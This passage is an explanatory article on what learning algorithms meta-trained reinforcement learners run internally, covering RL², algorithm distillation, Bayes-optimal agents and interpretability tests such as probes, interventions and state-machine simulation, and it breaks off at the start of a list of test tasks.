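# What algorithms do meta-trained reinforcement learners run inside?

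## What is a meta-trained reinforcement learner, and how can its algorithm be found?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that takes actions, learns from rewards by trial and error. Learning usually means changing the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A meta-trained reinforcement learner is a network that has been trained this way on many tasks, until it can learn a new one from experience while its weights stay fixed. Something in the running network must then act as a learning algorithm, and because nobody wrote that algorithm down, researchers have had to look for it.

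Training favours weights that earn reward, but this doesn't determine how the finished network works inside. The network might search over options and choose among them using an objective represented inside it, or it might run a procedure that merely worked well in training.

### States, rewards and values

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot chef that has to cook in a kitchen it has never seen. The same example can illustrate the basic terms. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as the robot standing at the stove with the left cupboard shut. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as opening the cupboard. A reward is a number that follows an action, say 1 when the robot finds the salt and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example,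 part of the robot's policy might be to open the left cupboard with probability 0.9 when it is at the stove.

The discount, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 for finding salt counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later. The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted future rewards from that state on, under a given policy. If the robot's next action is certain to produce the salt and no other reward will follow, its present state has a value of 1, and the state one step earlier has a value of 0.9.

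Learning algorithms seldom know true values, so they work with estimates, and the temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far two successive estimates disagree:

TD error = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimate for the state the agent just left, r is the reward it received, and V(s′) is the estimate for the state it reached. Suppose the robot's estimate is 0.5 for the stove and 1 for the spice shelf, and it walks from the stove to the shelf without receiving a reward. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the estimate for the stove was too low. TD learning adds a fraction of the error to the estimate, and this fraction is called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.54. Estimating the values of a fixed policy is called policy evaluation, and choosing actions to raise reward is called control.

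### The outer loop and the inner loop

An ordinary reinforcement learner would have to start over with each new task, such as working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Meta-training trains a network on many tasks drawn from a task distribution (the set of possible tasks and their probabilities), so that it can adapt quickly to whichever one it gets. Beck and colleagues distinguish two loops in this process. The outer loop is the training that changes the network's weights across tasks. The inner loop is the learning within a single task, which in the designs relevant here happens in the activations, the numbers that flow through the network as it runs.

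Two groups published the same basic design in November 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both used a recurrent network, which carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. In RL² the input at each step has four parts: the current state, the last action, the reward that action brought, and a flag that marks the end of an episode, meaning one run from a starting state to a finish. This record of the current task is the network's context. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next as long as the task stays the same, and the experimenters wipe it when a new task begins. (Terms differ here. Duan and colleagues call the whole stretch on one task a trial, and Wang and colleagues call it an episode.)

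The outer loop is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole stretch. This objective rewards exploration. Duan and colleagues tested RL² in mazes where the target stayed in place for several episodes, so searching in the first episode could shorten the later ones.

Such a network can go on learning after its weights are frozen because its hidden state keeps changing. The hidden state at step t is h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), where x(t) is the input and f contains the weights. Freezing the weights fixes f, but h still depends on everything that has happened in the task so far, and the action depends on h. Similarly, a pocket calculator can keep a running total without any change to its circuits.

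### One episode with two arms

Alver and Precup (2021) give the simplest case to follow step by step in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* They trained an RL²-type agent on a two-armed bandit. In a bandit task, the agent only chooses which arm to pull, and each arm has its own chance of giving a reward. Here, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other never gives any. The agent gets ten pulls and starts without knowing which arm is which.

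The hidden state starts blank and the first pull is random. If the agent pulls the left arm and gets no reward, the next input contains the action "left" and the reward 0. This changes the hidden state, and the policy switches to the right arm for the remaining nine pulls, for a total of 9. If the left arm gives a reward, the agent stays with it and collects 10. The average of the two is 9.5, which is what the trained agent scored. The same weights produce both behaviors because the rewards change the hidden state differently.

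Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 recurrent units on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each. Each arm's chance of giving a reward could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so, as in most bandit problems, a single unrewarded pull was weak evidence that an arm was bad. They then set the learning rate to zero and ran the network on 300 new bandits. It lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling. It lost more than the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for this problem (no other method does better on average when the odds are unknown at the start). These scores average the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they describe the design at its best and not a typical run. When the researchers removed only the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance.

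The inner-loop algorithm need not resemble the outer-loop one. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the network eleven arms and five pulls. Nine arms paid 1, one paid 5, and the eleventh paid at most 1, but the exact amount encoded which arm was worth 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the arm worth 5, whereas UCB and Thompson sampling have no way to use such a clue.

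In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, a later paper from much the same group, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) compared the learning rates of the inner and outer loops. They trained a network with an outer learning rate of 0.00005 on bandits whose odds shifted at varying speeds. With the weights frozen, the network's choices implied learning rates orders of magnitude larger, and these rates rose when the odds became more volatile.

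"Learning algorithm" may be too strong a term for some of what these agents do. Alver and Precup's agent only has to tell two tasks apart, and it can do that with one pull. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the hypothesis that early meta-trained networks did much the same on a larger scale. They identified the training tasks most similar to the new one and acted as if they were facing one of those. That would explain why such networks performed well only on tasks close to their training tasks. According to the survey, more recent networks generalize better, and why they do is an open problem.

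### Reinforcement pretraining and supervised pretraining

Training RL² on reward did not always produce the best algorithm its network could run. On bandits with 5 arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected an average total reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for the Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, against 463.7. To find out whether the network was too weak, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to copy the choices of the Gittins index, and it matched the Gittins score.

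Their check compares supervised pretraining, which gives the network targets to copy, with reinforcement pretraining. In reinforcement pretraining, the outer loop uses a reinforcement learning objective, either return (the total reward) or accurate value estimates, and the network is given no algorithm or correct actions to imitate.

The best-known example of the supervised kind is algorithm distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each full learning history, from the clumsy start to the competent end. Then they trained a transformer, a network that processes a whole sequence by letting each position draw on the others through a mechanism named attention. Its job was to predict every next action in a history from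 what came before. The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded action:

L = −Σ log P(action at t | history before t, observation at t)

Actions late in a history are better than early ones, so the transformer has to model the improvement to predict actions well, provided its context is long enough to span several episodes. A comparison model trained only on expert play, which shows no improvement, did poorly on the bandit test.

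Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a decision-pretrained transformer to predict a task's optimal action from a set of interactions with that task. They can compute the optimal action because they built the task. The targets include no examples of exploration, yet the trained network explores about as well as hand-designed algorithms. This is because a network that minimizes log-loss on the best action gives each action the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Drawing an action from those probabilities amounts to posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence under certain conditions.

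Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call it "less surprising" to find a known algorithm in a network after supervised pretraining. In algorithm distillation, this is because the training data are records of that algorithm at work. The decision-pretrained transformer is a subtler case, but there too a known algorithm follows from the choice of training target. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) covers both methods in one theory, as imitation of an expert algorithm. Reinforcement pretraining scores only the results. If a textbook method appears after such training, the training found it without an example to copy, and this is evidence about which algorithms such training tends to produce.

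This contrast is limited because training a network to imitate an algorithm does not guarantee that the network runs that algorithm. The network trained by algorithm distillation learned from less data than the algorithm it imitated, so it was not an exact copy. An imitation loss also measures only actions, and a network can match an algorithm's choices while computing them differently, so even a supervised network's internal computation needs to be examined.

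### Four grades of evidence

A behavioural fit compares the network's choices with those of a known algorithm. Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to a network's choices on bandits with shifting odds. The rule moves an estimate towards each new reward by a set fraction of the difference, called the learning rate. It described the network better when the learning rate could vary between blocks of episodes. Adding a parameter for unexplained lapses improved the fit again, so they concluded that the network's algorithm "is not exactly Rescorla-Wagner". Fits can rule out an algorithm in this way, but they cannot pick out one algorithm from several that make the same choices. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute in radically different ways. For example, one bandit player could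 keep a running average for each arm, while another could store counts of wins and losses and divide when choosing. No record of their pulls would distinguish them. Wang and colleagues gave a similar warning about their best-known behavioural result, on a two-step choice task.

A probe is a simple decoder, usually linear, that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. If it succeeds on fresh data, the activations contain that information. Success doesn't show that the network uses the information, and this is where probes are most easily misread. For example, if a hidden state just stores the last ten rewards, a linear probe can recover their average perfectly, because the average is a linear function of the stored numbers, even if the network never computes it. With a flexible probe, there is a further risk that the probe itself works out the answer. One safeguard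 that Barez and colleagues describe is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

Interventions get at use. The researcher changes activations, attention or weights and watches what happens to behaviour. Suppose a probe has found that the vector w encodes the value of the left arm. Subtracting from the activations h their component along w,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

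removes what that probe could read. If the choices then deteriorate, they depended on something in that direction. Moving the component from one run into another tests the converse, whether the information is enough to shift the choice. The absence of an effect is harder to interpret, because a second copy elsewhere in the network may have taken over. A positive effect can mislead as well, since the change may work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Even a sound intervention tends to catch only part of a mechanism: Barez and colleagues put the typical share of behavioural variance that an identified circuit explains at 60 to 80 per cent. The kind of change also matters. Cutting off the reward input, as in the bandit experiment above, proves that the network depends on reward and leaves the computation in between untouched.

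The most demanding grade of evidence is showing from the weights themselves that a network computes a known algorithm. Wang, Blaser and colleagues wrote down weights for a transformer and proved that they make each layer carry out one update of a TD method. Such a proof holds even for untested inputs, which no fit or probe can guarantee. But proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training produces them. *Transformers as Decision Makers* also constructs weights that run reinforcement learning algorithms, and Wang, Blaser and colleagues object that nothing suggests any training would arrive at them. When they trained their own transformer, its weights converged to ones that implement TD. However, it used linear attention, a simplified variant, and their theoretical account of the training covers only a single layer and doesn't prove that training must end at these weights. Readings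 this complete come from small, simplified networks, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) counts scale among the main obstacles to reverse-engineering neural networks.

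## Why should training on many tasks produce a Bayesian agent?

To test what a network computes, researchers need a candidate algorithm to compare it with. For networks with memory that train on many tasks, one candidate is a Bayesian agent. Such an agent starts with a probability for each task it might be facing, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and uses them to choose its actions. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that this agent gets the best possible score on the training objective. The argument is simplest for a network that only predicts what comes next, but it also applies to networks that act.

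### From average loss to Bayes' rule

Suppose each training task is to predict the tosses of one of two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.2. In each training episode, we pick a coin at random and toss it several times without telling the network which coin it is. Before each toss, the network outputs a probability for heads. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

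The goal is a low expected loss, which is the loss averaged over the coins and all the sequences they could produce. Training estimates this average by taking the mean loss over sampled coins and tosses. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, and it approaches the true average as the samples accumulate. The task distribution therefore serves as the prior, the probabilities that hold before any evidence.

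In 1,000 runs, about 500 start with heads, 400 from coin A and 100 from coin B. On the second toss, the 400 give about 320 heads and the 100 give about 20, so heads comes up in 340 of the 500 runs, or 68 per cent. The network has received the same input in all 500 runs, so it has to make the same prediction in all of them. Predicting 0.68 gives an average loss of 0.627 on the second toss, compared with 0.693 for predicting 0.5 and 0.667 for predicting 0.8, as if coin A were certain.

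Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the probability of coin A is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and the chance of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The revised probabilities of the tasks are the posterior, and the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the posterior, is the posterior predictive. Bayes' rule enters the training through the sampling, without anyone programming it in, because coins that favour heads produce more of the runs that start with heads.

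The general proof takes a few lines. Let h be the history so far, x the next outcome, q(x|h) the network's prediction and p(x|h) the posterior predictive. After h, the expected loss on the next outcome is

−Σ p(x|h) log q(x|h) = −Σ p(x|h) log p(x|h) + Σ p(x|h) log( p(x|h) / q(x|h) )

with each sum running over the possible outcomes x. The first term on the right doesn't contain q, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same. The loss after each history is therefore lowest when the network predicts exactly what a Bayesian would.

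Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) applied this fact in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*. Experimenters usually know which task they have given the network, so they trained a separate module to predict the task from the history, again with log-loss. For a given history, the true tasks in the training data are samples from the posterior, so a flexible enough module learns to output the posterior.

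### Many tasks as one task with a hidden part

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so the coin argument needs an extra step. Humplik and colleagues treat the whole task distribution as a single task with a partly hidden state. The full state is a pair (s, w), where s is the ordinary state, such as the agent's position in a maze, and w is the identity of the task, such as the target's location. At the start, w is drawn at random, and it then stays fixed. The agent observes s and its rewards but never w. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

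The agent's belief state b is the posterior over w given everything observed so far. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, Bayes' rule gives

new b(w) ∝ b(w) · P(r, s′ | s, a, w)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to sum to 1. The probability that the agent would choose a is missing from this formula. An agent that cannot see w is equally likely to choose a in every task, given the same history, so only the consequences of the choice are evidence. If somebody who knew the task had chosen the action, the choice would be a clue as well.

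The belief state is a sufficient statistic, so the best action depends on the history only through s and b. Beck and colleagues explain that one can therefore build a new decision problem in which b is part of the state. In this "Bayes-adaptive" problem, an exploratory action leads to a more informed state, and the agent can value it like any other action. The formulation is still in use, for example in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025).

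The outer loop searches for the policy with the highest average return over sampled tasks. The Bayes-optimal agent is by definition the one with the highest expected return when it has to find out which task it is in. The claim that perfect training produces an agent that acts Bayes-optimally therefore nearly restates the training objective. A bandit problem is enough to show what such an agent has to do.

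### What a bandit player has to remember

Suppose an arm pays 1 with an unknown probability θ and otherwise pays 0. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, the prior is the distribution Beta(1,1). The density of Beta(α,β) is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α+β). By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the density by θ and each failure by 1−θ, so a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. After three successes in four pulls, the belief is Beta(4,2), and the chance that the next pull pays is 4/6, or 2/3.

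The order of the results doesn't matter. A failure followed by three successes also leads to Beta(4,2), so the counts of successes and failures are a sufficient statistic for the arm. Storing only the counts saves a great deal of memory, because twenty pulls on a two-armed bandit can produce about 1.1 trillion different records of arms and payoffs but only 1,771 combinations of counts. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the same idea for coin tosses with a state machine, a diagram in which each outcome leads from one state to the next. Heads then tails leads to the same state as tails then heads.

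An agent that stored only the mean could not tell how far to move it after a new result, or how much it might learn from another pull. For example, Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,10) both have a mean of 0.5, but one more success raises the first mean to 0.667 and the second only to 0.524.

### What an exploratory pull is worth

Suppose two pulls are left. One arm is known to pay 0.55 every time, and the other has a Beta(1,1) prior, so its expected payoff is 0.5. With only one pull left, the known arm would be the better choice. With two, the agent can use what it learns from the first. If the unknown arm pays, which has a probability of 0.5, its mean rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again. If it doesn't pay, its mean falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to the known arm. The expected total is

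0.5 + 0.5 × (2/3) + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

The known arm pulled twice yields 1.10. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore starts with the arm that looks worse.

If the known arm paid slightly more, 5/9 or about 0.556, both plans would have the same expected total. With three pulls left, this break-even payment rises to 0.591, because more pulls remain in which to profit from an early success. The Gittins index is the break-even payment for an endless series of pulls, with each later reward discounted by a constant factor. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) describes how to find it by comparing the uncertain arm with a safe arm that always pays the same amount, and adjusting that amount until starting with either arm is equally good.

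*The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) also gives an equivalent definition, in which the index is the highest discounted average reward per pull that a player can get from an arm by choosing when to stop. The two-pull case, which has no discount, shows why the definitions agree. A player who stops after a failure expects a reward of 5/6 from an average of 1.5 pulls, and 5/6 divided by 1.5 is again 5/9.

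Gittins proved that always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal. This makes large bandits manageable, because each arm's index can be calculated separately. But Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, call the theorem "rather fragile". It requires independent arms, so it doesn't cover the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, in which one arm's payoff revealed which other arm was best. *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016) adds that an optimal index rule exists only when rewards are discounted. For a fixed number of equally weighted pulls, as in the bandits of Duan and colleagues, the Gittins index only approximates Bayes-optimal play. RL²'s slight lead over the index on five arms therefore doesn't mean it beat the optimum.

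### When the argument holds

The network needs enough capacity for some setting of its weights to attain the optimum. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that the network must at least be able to represent every distinct state the Bayes-optimal solution uses. They add that nobody knows how to measure a network's effective capacity precisely.

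Training also has to find those weights, which is harder for action than for prediction. An agent that never tries an arm gets no data about it, whereas a predictor gets the same tosses whatever it predicts. The gain from exploring can also be tiny compared with the variation in reward between tasks. In the two-pull example, the gain is 0.008 per task, while the total reward from exploring has a standard deviation of 0.65 across tasks. The standard error of the average reward therefore shrinks to the size of the gain only after about 6,000 sampled tasks. RL²'s shortfall on 50 arms looks like a failure to find the weights, since the same architecture reached the Gittins score when trained by imitation.

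The guarantee also holds only on average over the training distribution, and the agent can do badly on other tasks. Suppose the network trained on coins A and B now gets a fair coin. A Bayesian whose prior contains only A and B gives a fair coin a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Whenever heads is three ahead, the odds in favour of coin A are 64 to 1 and the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is 0.79, although the true chance is 0.5. Alver and Precup give this kind of explanation for an RL² agent that had learned to run a simulated ant robot forwards but could not run it backwards. Running backwards was not a training task, so the agent could not form the right belief about it. A small training set causes a milder version of the problem. If training reuses the same 100 tasks, the optimum is the Bayesian agent whose prior contains only those 100.

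The optimum also depends on how training generates the agent's experience. A Bayes-optimal agent is risk-neutral, so it is indifferent between a sure payoff of 0 and an even bet on winning or losing 1. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) changed the training so that the environment seemed to anticipate the agent's actions. For example, if another agent intervenes during training to make the learner's plans more likely to succeed, the learner becomes risk-seeking. This is still meta-training, but it no longer leads to a Bayes-optimal agent for the original tasks.

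### Best behaviour and the mechanism behind it

If all the conditions hold, the argument establishes how the network behaves on its training distribution, but it constrains the network's internal computation less. If two histories leave a network with identical activations, it will respond identically to everything that follows. An optimal network must therefore have different activations after two histories whenever the best response to some later input differs between them. This sets a minimum on what the network must remember, but the network may remember more, and it may store the information in any format. Ortega and colleagues note that the states a network learns need not be minimal, and that training from different random starting weights gives different state machines.

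Humplik and colleagues observe that an agent can act optimally in many tasks without tracking the full belief state. In the two-pull bandit, the rule "try the unknown arm, stay with it if it gives a reward, otherwise switch" achieves the optimal expected total of 1.108. A network could follow this rule with one bit of memory and no probabilities. Another network might calculate the expected total of each plan before every pull and choose the plan with the higher total. Both networks make the same Bayes-optimal choices, but only the second compares options while it runs.

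Ortega and colleagues expect a well-trained network to track the sufficient statistics internally, with its changing activations working as a state machine, as well as behave like a Bayesian agent. Minimising expected loss doesn't guarantee this internal tracking, so Mikulik and colleagues tested for it by comparing the internal states of trained networks with those of Bayes-optimal agents.

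## Do recurrent agents track Bayesian beliefs inside?

Mikulik and colleagues picked 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal agent exactly. They trained recurrent networks on these tasks and compared them with the optimal agents, first by behaviour and then by internal state. In ten of the tasks, the network predicts the next item in a random sequence, such as a coin toss or a draw from a bell curve with an unknown centre. The other four are two-armed bandits. Each episode lasts 20 steps and has its own parameter, such as the coin's bias, which the network never sees.

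The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store and erase. Their layers had 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM carries two vectors of that width from step to step, so the internal state had 64 or 512 numbers, whereas the Bayes-optimal agents need only two to four. The prediction networks were trained on log-loss and the bandit networks on discounted reward, so only the bandit networks are examples of reinforcement pretraining.

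For each task, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting weights and evaluated them on 500 episodes. They scored predictions by their Kullback-Leibler divergence from the Bayesian predictions. For bandits they compared only total reward, because several policies can be equally good. By these measures the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. The ten networks behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same behaviour.

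An agent doesn't need a running belief to behave this well. Mikulik and colleagues also trained non-recurrent networks that took a fixed window of recent steps as input. When the window covered the whole episode, these networks almost matched the LSTMs on some of the tasks, although they had no internal state to update.

### When one machine simulates another

To compare internal states, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. With its weights frozen, a recurrent network is a state machine: the current state and the next input together determine the output and the next state. The Bayes-optimal agent is a state machine too, and its states are its beliefs. A machine M simulates a machine N if there is a mapping φ from the states of N to the states of M that meets two conditions:

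- Transitions: if an input takes N from state s to state s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′).
- Outputs: for every state s and every input, N's output in state s equals M's output in state φ(s).

If each machine simulates the other, they count as computationally equivalent.

A toy network shows how simulation can work in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose its state is a single number h, which starts at 0, and each coin toss changes it to

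new h = h/3 + x

where x is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Heads-tails-heads leads to 0.778, tails-heads-heads to 1.222 and heads-heads-tails to −0.556. In fact every sequence leads to a different number, so the network records the full history. Suppose also that its output layer gives the correct Bayesian prediction for each of these numbers. The Bayes-optimal agent only counts heads and tails. For all histories of up to 20 tosses, it needs 231 states, and the toy network has 2,097,151.

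The Bayes-optimal agent simulates the toy network. The mapping φ takes each value of h to the counts for the sequence that produced it, so 0.778, 1.222 and −0.556 all map to "two heads, one tail". After one more heads, the two machines are still in corresponding states, and their predictions agree. For the toy network to simulate the agent, φ would have to map "two heads, one tail" to a single value of h. If that value is 0.778, the transitions don't match for the two sequences that end at 1.222 and −0.556.

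Real networks have continuous states and too many histories to list, so Mikulik and colleagues used an approximate version of the test. They fed both agents the same inputs. In the bandits, the trained network played and the Bayes-optimal agent received the record of its arms and rewards. They then reduced the network's state to its leading principal components, the directions in which it varied most, keeping as many components as there are numbers in the Bayes-optimal agent's state. They used 500 episodes to train a small neural network to serve as φ and tested it on 500 new ones. State dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the mapped states and the other agent's real states. Output dissimilarity is the difference between the outputs before and after the mapping, measured as in the behavioural comparison.

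### A good match in one direction

Both dissimilarities were almost negligible when mapping from the trained networks to the Bayes-optimal agents, so the Bayes-optimal agent simulates the trained network. The reverse mapping, from beliefs to network states, often gave the wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks' states aren't minimal. A network may reach different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, and nothing in its training penalises this.

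The toy network shows how such extra states can make the outputs wrong. A mapping trained to minimise squared error maps each belief to the average of the states that correspond to it. For two heads and one tail, that average is 0.481, a state that no sequence of three tosses produces, so the output layer never had to give a sensible prediction from it. The test procedure may add to the problem. To get an output from a mapped belief, the researchers had to rebuild the whole network state, setting the components they had dropped to their average values. The components they kept explained between 88 and 97 per cent of the variance in the trained networks' states, but the rest could still have affected the output.

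The successful mapping from network states to beliefs is weaker evidence than it looks, because such a mapping must exist for any optimal network, however it works inside. An optimal network has to distinguish histories that call for different predictions later, and in the coin task those are all histories with different counts, so each network state corresponds to one belief. The experiment does show that a small neural network can learn this mapping from a few leading components.

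### The reservoir effect

Untrained networks also did well on part of the test. In the bandit tasks, when the researchers mapped the states of networks with random weights to beliefs, state dissimilarity was already low, and training often made no significant difference. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network is likely to follow a different trajectory for each input history and so memorises its inputs. The toy network is an example, because it is untrained and its factor of one third was an arbitrary choice. A flexible decoder can learn that 0.778 and 1.222 both mean two heads and one tail, but then the decoder is counting the flips and the network is only storing them.

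Recovering the belief from a trained network with a probe means little unless the same probe fails, or does much worse, on an untrained network of the same size.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks of 50 units by TD learning to estimate value in tasks that neuroscientists had given to mice. In one task, an odour signals a reward that arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but on a tenth of the trials no reward comes, so during the wait it is uncertain whether a reward is on its way. A linear probe of the trained networks' activity explained 67 per cent of the variance in the exact Bayesian beliefs, compared with 41 per cent for the same networks before training. More than half of the probe's apparent success therefore didn't depend on training.

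Hennig and colleagues also built random networks in which they trained only the final readout. The best of these estimated value nearly as well as the fully trained networks, but differed from them more clearly in how their activity changed over time. After an odour, the exact belief returns to its resting point at 14 time steps, once the last possible moment for a reward has passed. The fully trained networks returned at about that time, but these random networks took around 200 steps to settle after an odour and just as long after a reward. In the exact beliefs, an odour has a longer-lasting effect than a reward, and the same was true in every fully trained 50-unit network.

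These networks chose no actions, and each learned a single task, so they are related to meta-trained agents but not examples of them. In another task, the closest to meta-learning, the reward was small or large for blocks of five trials, and the network had to infer the current kind of block from the rewards. Its activity settled in a different region for each kind. The two regions merged after a long enough wait without input, but they stayed separate for all the waiting times that occurred in training.

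A second kind of control checks whether a probe is reading the belief or a quantity that resembles it. In the earlier example, one coin has a 0.8 chance of heads and the other 0.2. If b is the probability that the coin is the first one, the predicted chance of heads is 0.2 + 0.6b. A linear probe that can read the prediction can therefore read the belief equally well, whichever of them the network computes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests for this in language models that read sequences from 40 random processes with hidden states. The probes recovered more about the beliefs than the models' next-token predictions could account for, and the surplus was larger for the processes where theory predicts a larger one. For one process, beliefs and predictions are linearly equivalent, as with the two coins, so no linear probe can tell them apart.

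### What the memory keeps and what it loses

Alver and Precup tested, without decoding, whether a belief about the task could replace the network's memory. They trained a second agent, RL¹, whose hidden state they wiped after every episode. From the second episode on, they told it which task it was in. If RL² carries only a belief about the task from one episode to the next, the two agents should perform alike.

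Alver and Precup conclude that the hidden state acts as a belief state, based on tests in a two-armed bandit with one winning arm and a corridor with a goal at one end. In the corridor, both agents searched during the first episode and walked straight to the goal in the second. But in both tasks the first episode reveals which arm wins or where the goal is, so the belief afterwards is either 0 or 1. A network that only remembers "left" or "right" would pass these tests, so they cannot show whether the agent represents degrees of uncertainty.

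Alver and Precup also use the belief account to explain failures, such as memory-based agents doing no better than chance on the Alchemy benchmark unless they learned the task's identity during training. They say Alchemy is too complex for such an agent to form an accurate belief. This may be right, but one could say the same after almost any failure, so the explanation needs an independent measurement of what the agent believed.

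Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, estimated the mutual information between hidden states and exact or approximate beliefs throughout training. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. One environment was a T-shaped maze where a signal at the entrance shows which way to turn at the far end, and the agent has to remember it along a 50-step corridor. With no uncertainty left about position or layout, a hidden state could reveal at most 6.67 bits about the belief. Networks that learned the optimal policy reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. Across networks and stages of training, mutual information correlated with return at 0.82.

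A pure memoriser would also score high on this measure, so Lambrechts and colleagues added a control. They gave the environment extra hidden variables that drifted at random and did not affect reward, and fed the network noisy readings of them. As training went on, the hidden states carried more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. This continued long after the policy had become optimal. There is no reason to expect a random reservoir to favour the relevant variables, so this is better evidence of a learned summary than a high score alone. As in Hennig and colleagues' work, each network learned one environment, not a distribution of tasks.

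To become minimal, a network must discard not only irrelevant variables but also the details of relevant observations once it has used them. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, tested for this second kind of discarding in networks that had to track a drifting quantity from noisy measurements. The noise level varied between sequences and was never given to the networks, so each sequence resembled a small task. The exact Bayesian solution is based on the Kalman filter, which combines the old estimate with each new measurement, weighted by their reliability, and then no longer needs the measurement.

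One set of probes was trained to recover the posterior from the hidden state, and another to recover past measurements. The comparison was a "copycat" that only stores a window of recent measurements. The trained networks had 13 units for sequences of 40 measurements, so they could not simply store every measurement. They estimated the hidden quantity accurately, but they retained more about past measurements than the optimal filter does, and the posterior was harder to decode from their hidden states than from the copycat's. Cutting the networks to five units should have forced them to compress, but it didn't make them any more Bayesian inside.

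Kalburge and Lengyel call it a "readout fallacy" to infer Bayesian computation from a successful decoder, since the raw inputs are themselves a sufficient statistic. Their result also looks like weaker support for the idea that networks track Bayesian beliefs than that of Mikulik and colleagues, who could at least recover the beliefs well. The training objectives may explain some of the difference. Kalburge and Lengyel trained their networks with squared error to output a single best estimate. The prediction networks of Mikulik and colleagues had to output a whole probability distribution, so they needed some measure of uncertainty to score well.

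### Adding prediction to reward

If the objective matters, training an agent to predict should bring its internal states closer to Bayesian beliefs. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary RL² with a version that also learns to predict its next observation and reward. In both agents, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units, and the layers that choose actions receive only the bottleneck's output.

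In RL², reward trains the whole network. In the predictive version, the bottleneck describes a probability distribution over a hidden variable m, and two small decoders use a sample of m and the chosen action a to predict what comes next. Training raises, at each step,

log p(next observation | m, a) + log p(next reward | m, a) − 0.01 × KL(new distribution ‖ previous distribution)

The first two terms reward accurate predictions. The third penalises the network for changing its distribution more than the predictions require, much as a Bayesian starts from the old belief and updates it only as far as the evidence justifies. The reward signal trains only the layers that choose actions, not the recurrent layer. The predictive version is therefore not purely reinforcement pretraining, although the network isn't given an algorithm or correct actions to copy.

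Kuo and colleagues tested both agents on six classes of task with known Bayes-optimal solutions:

- a two-armed bandit with fixed odds, as in the earlier study;
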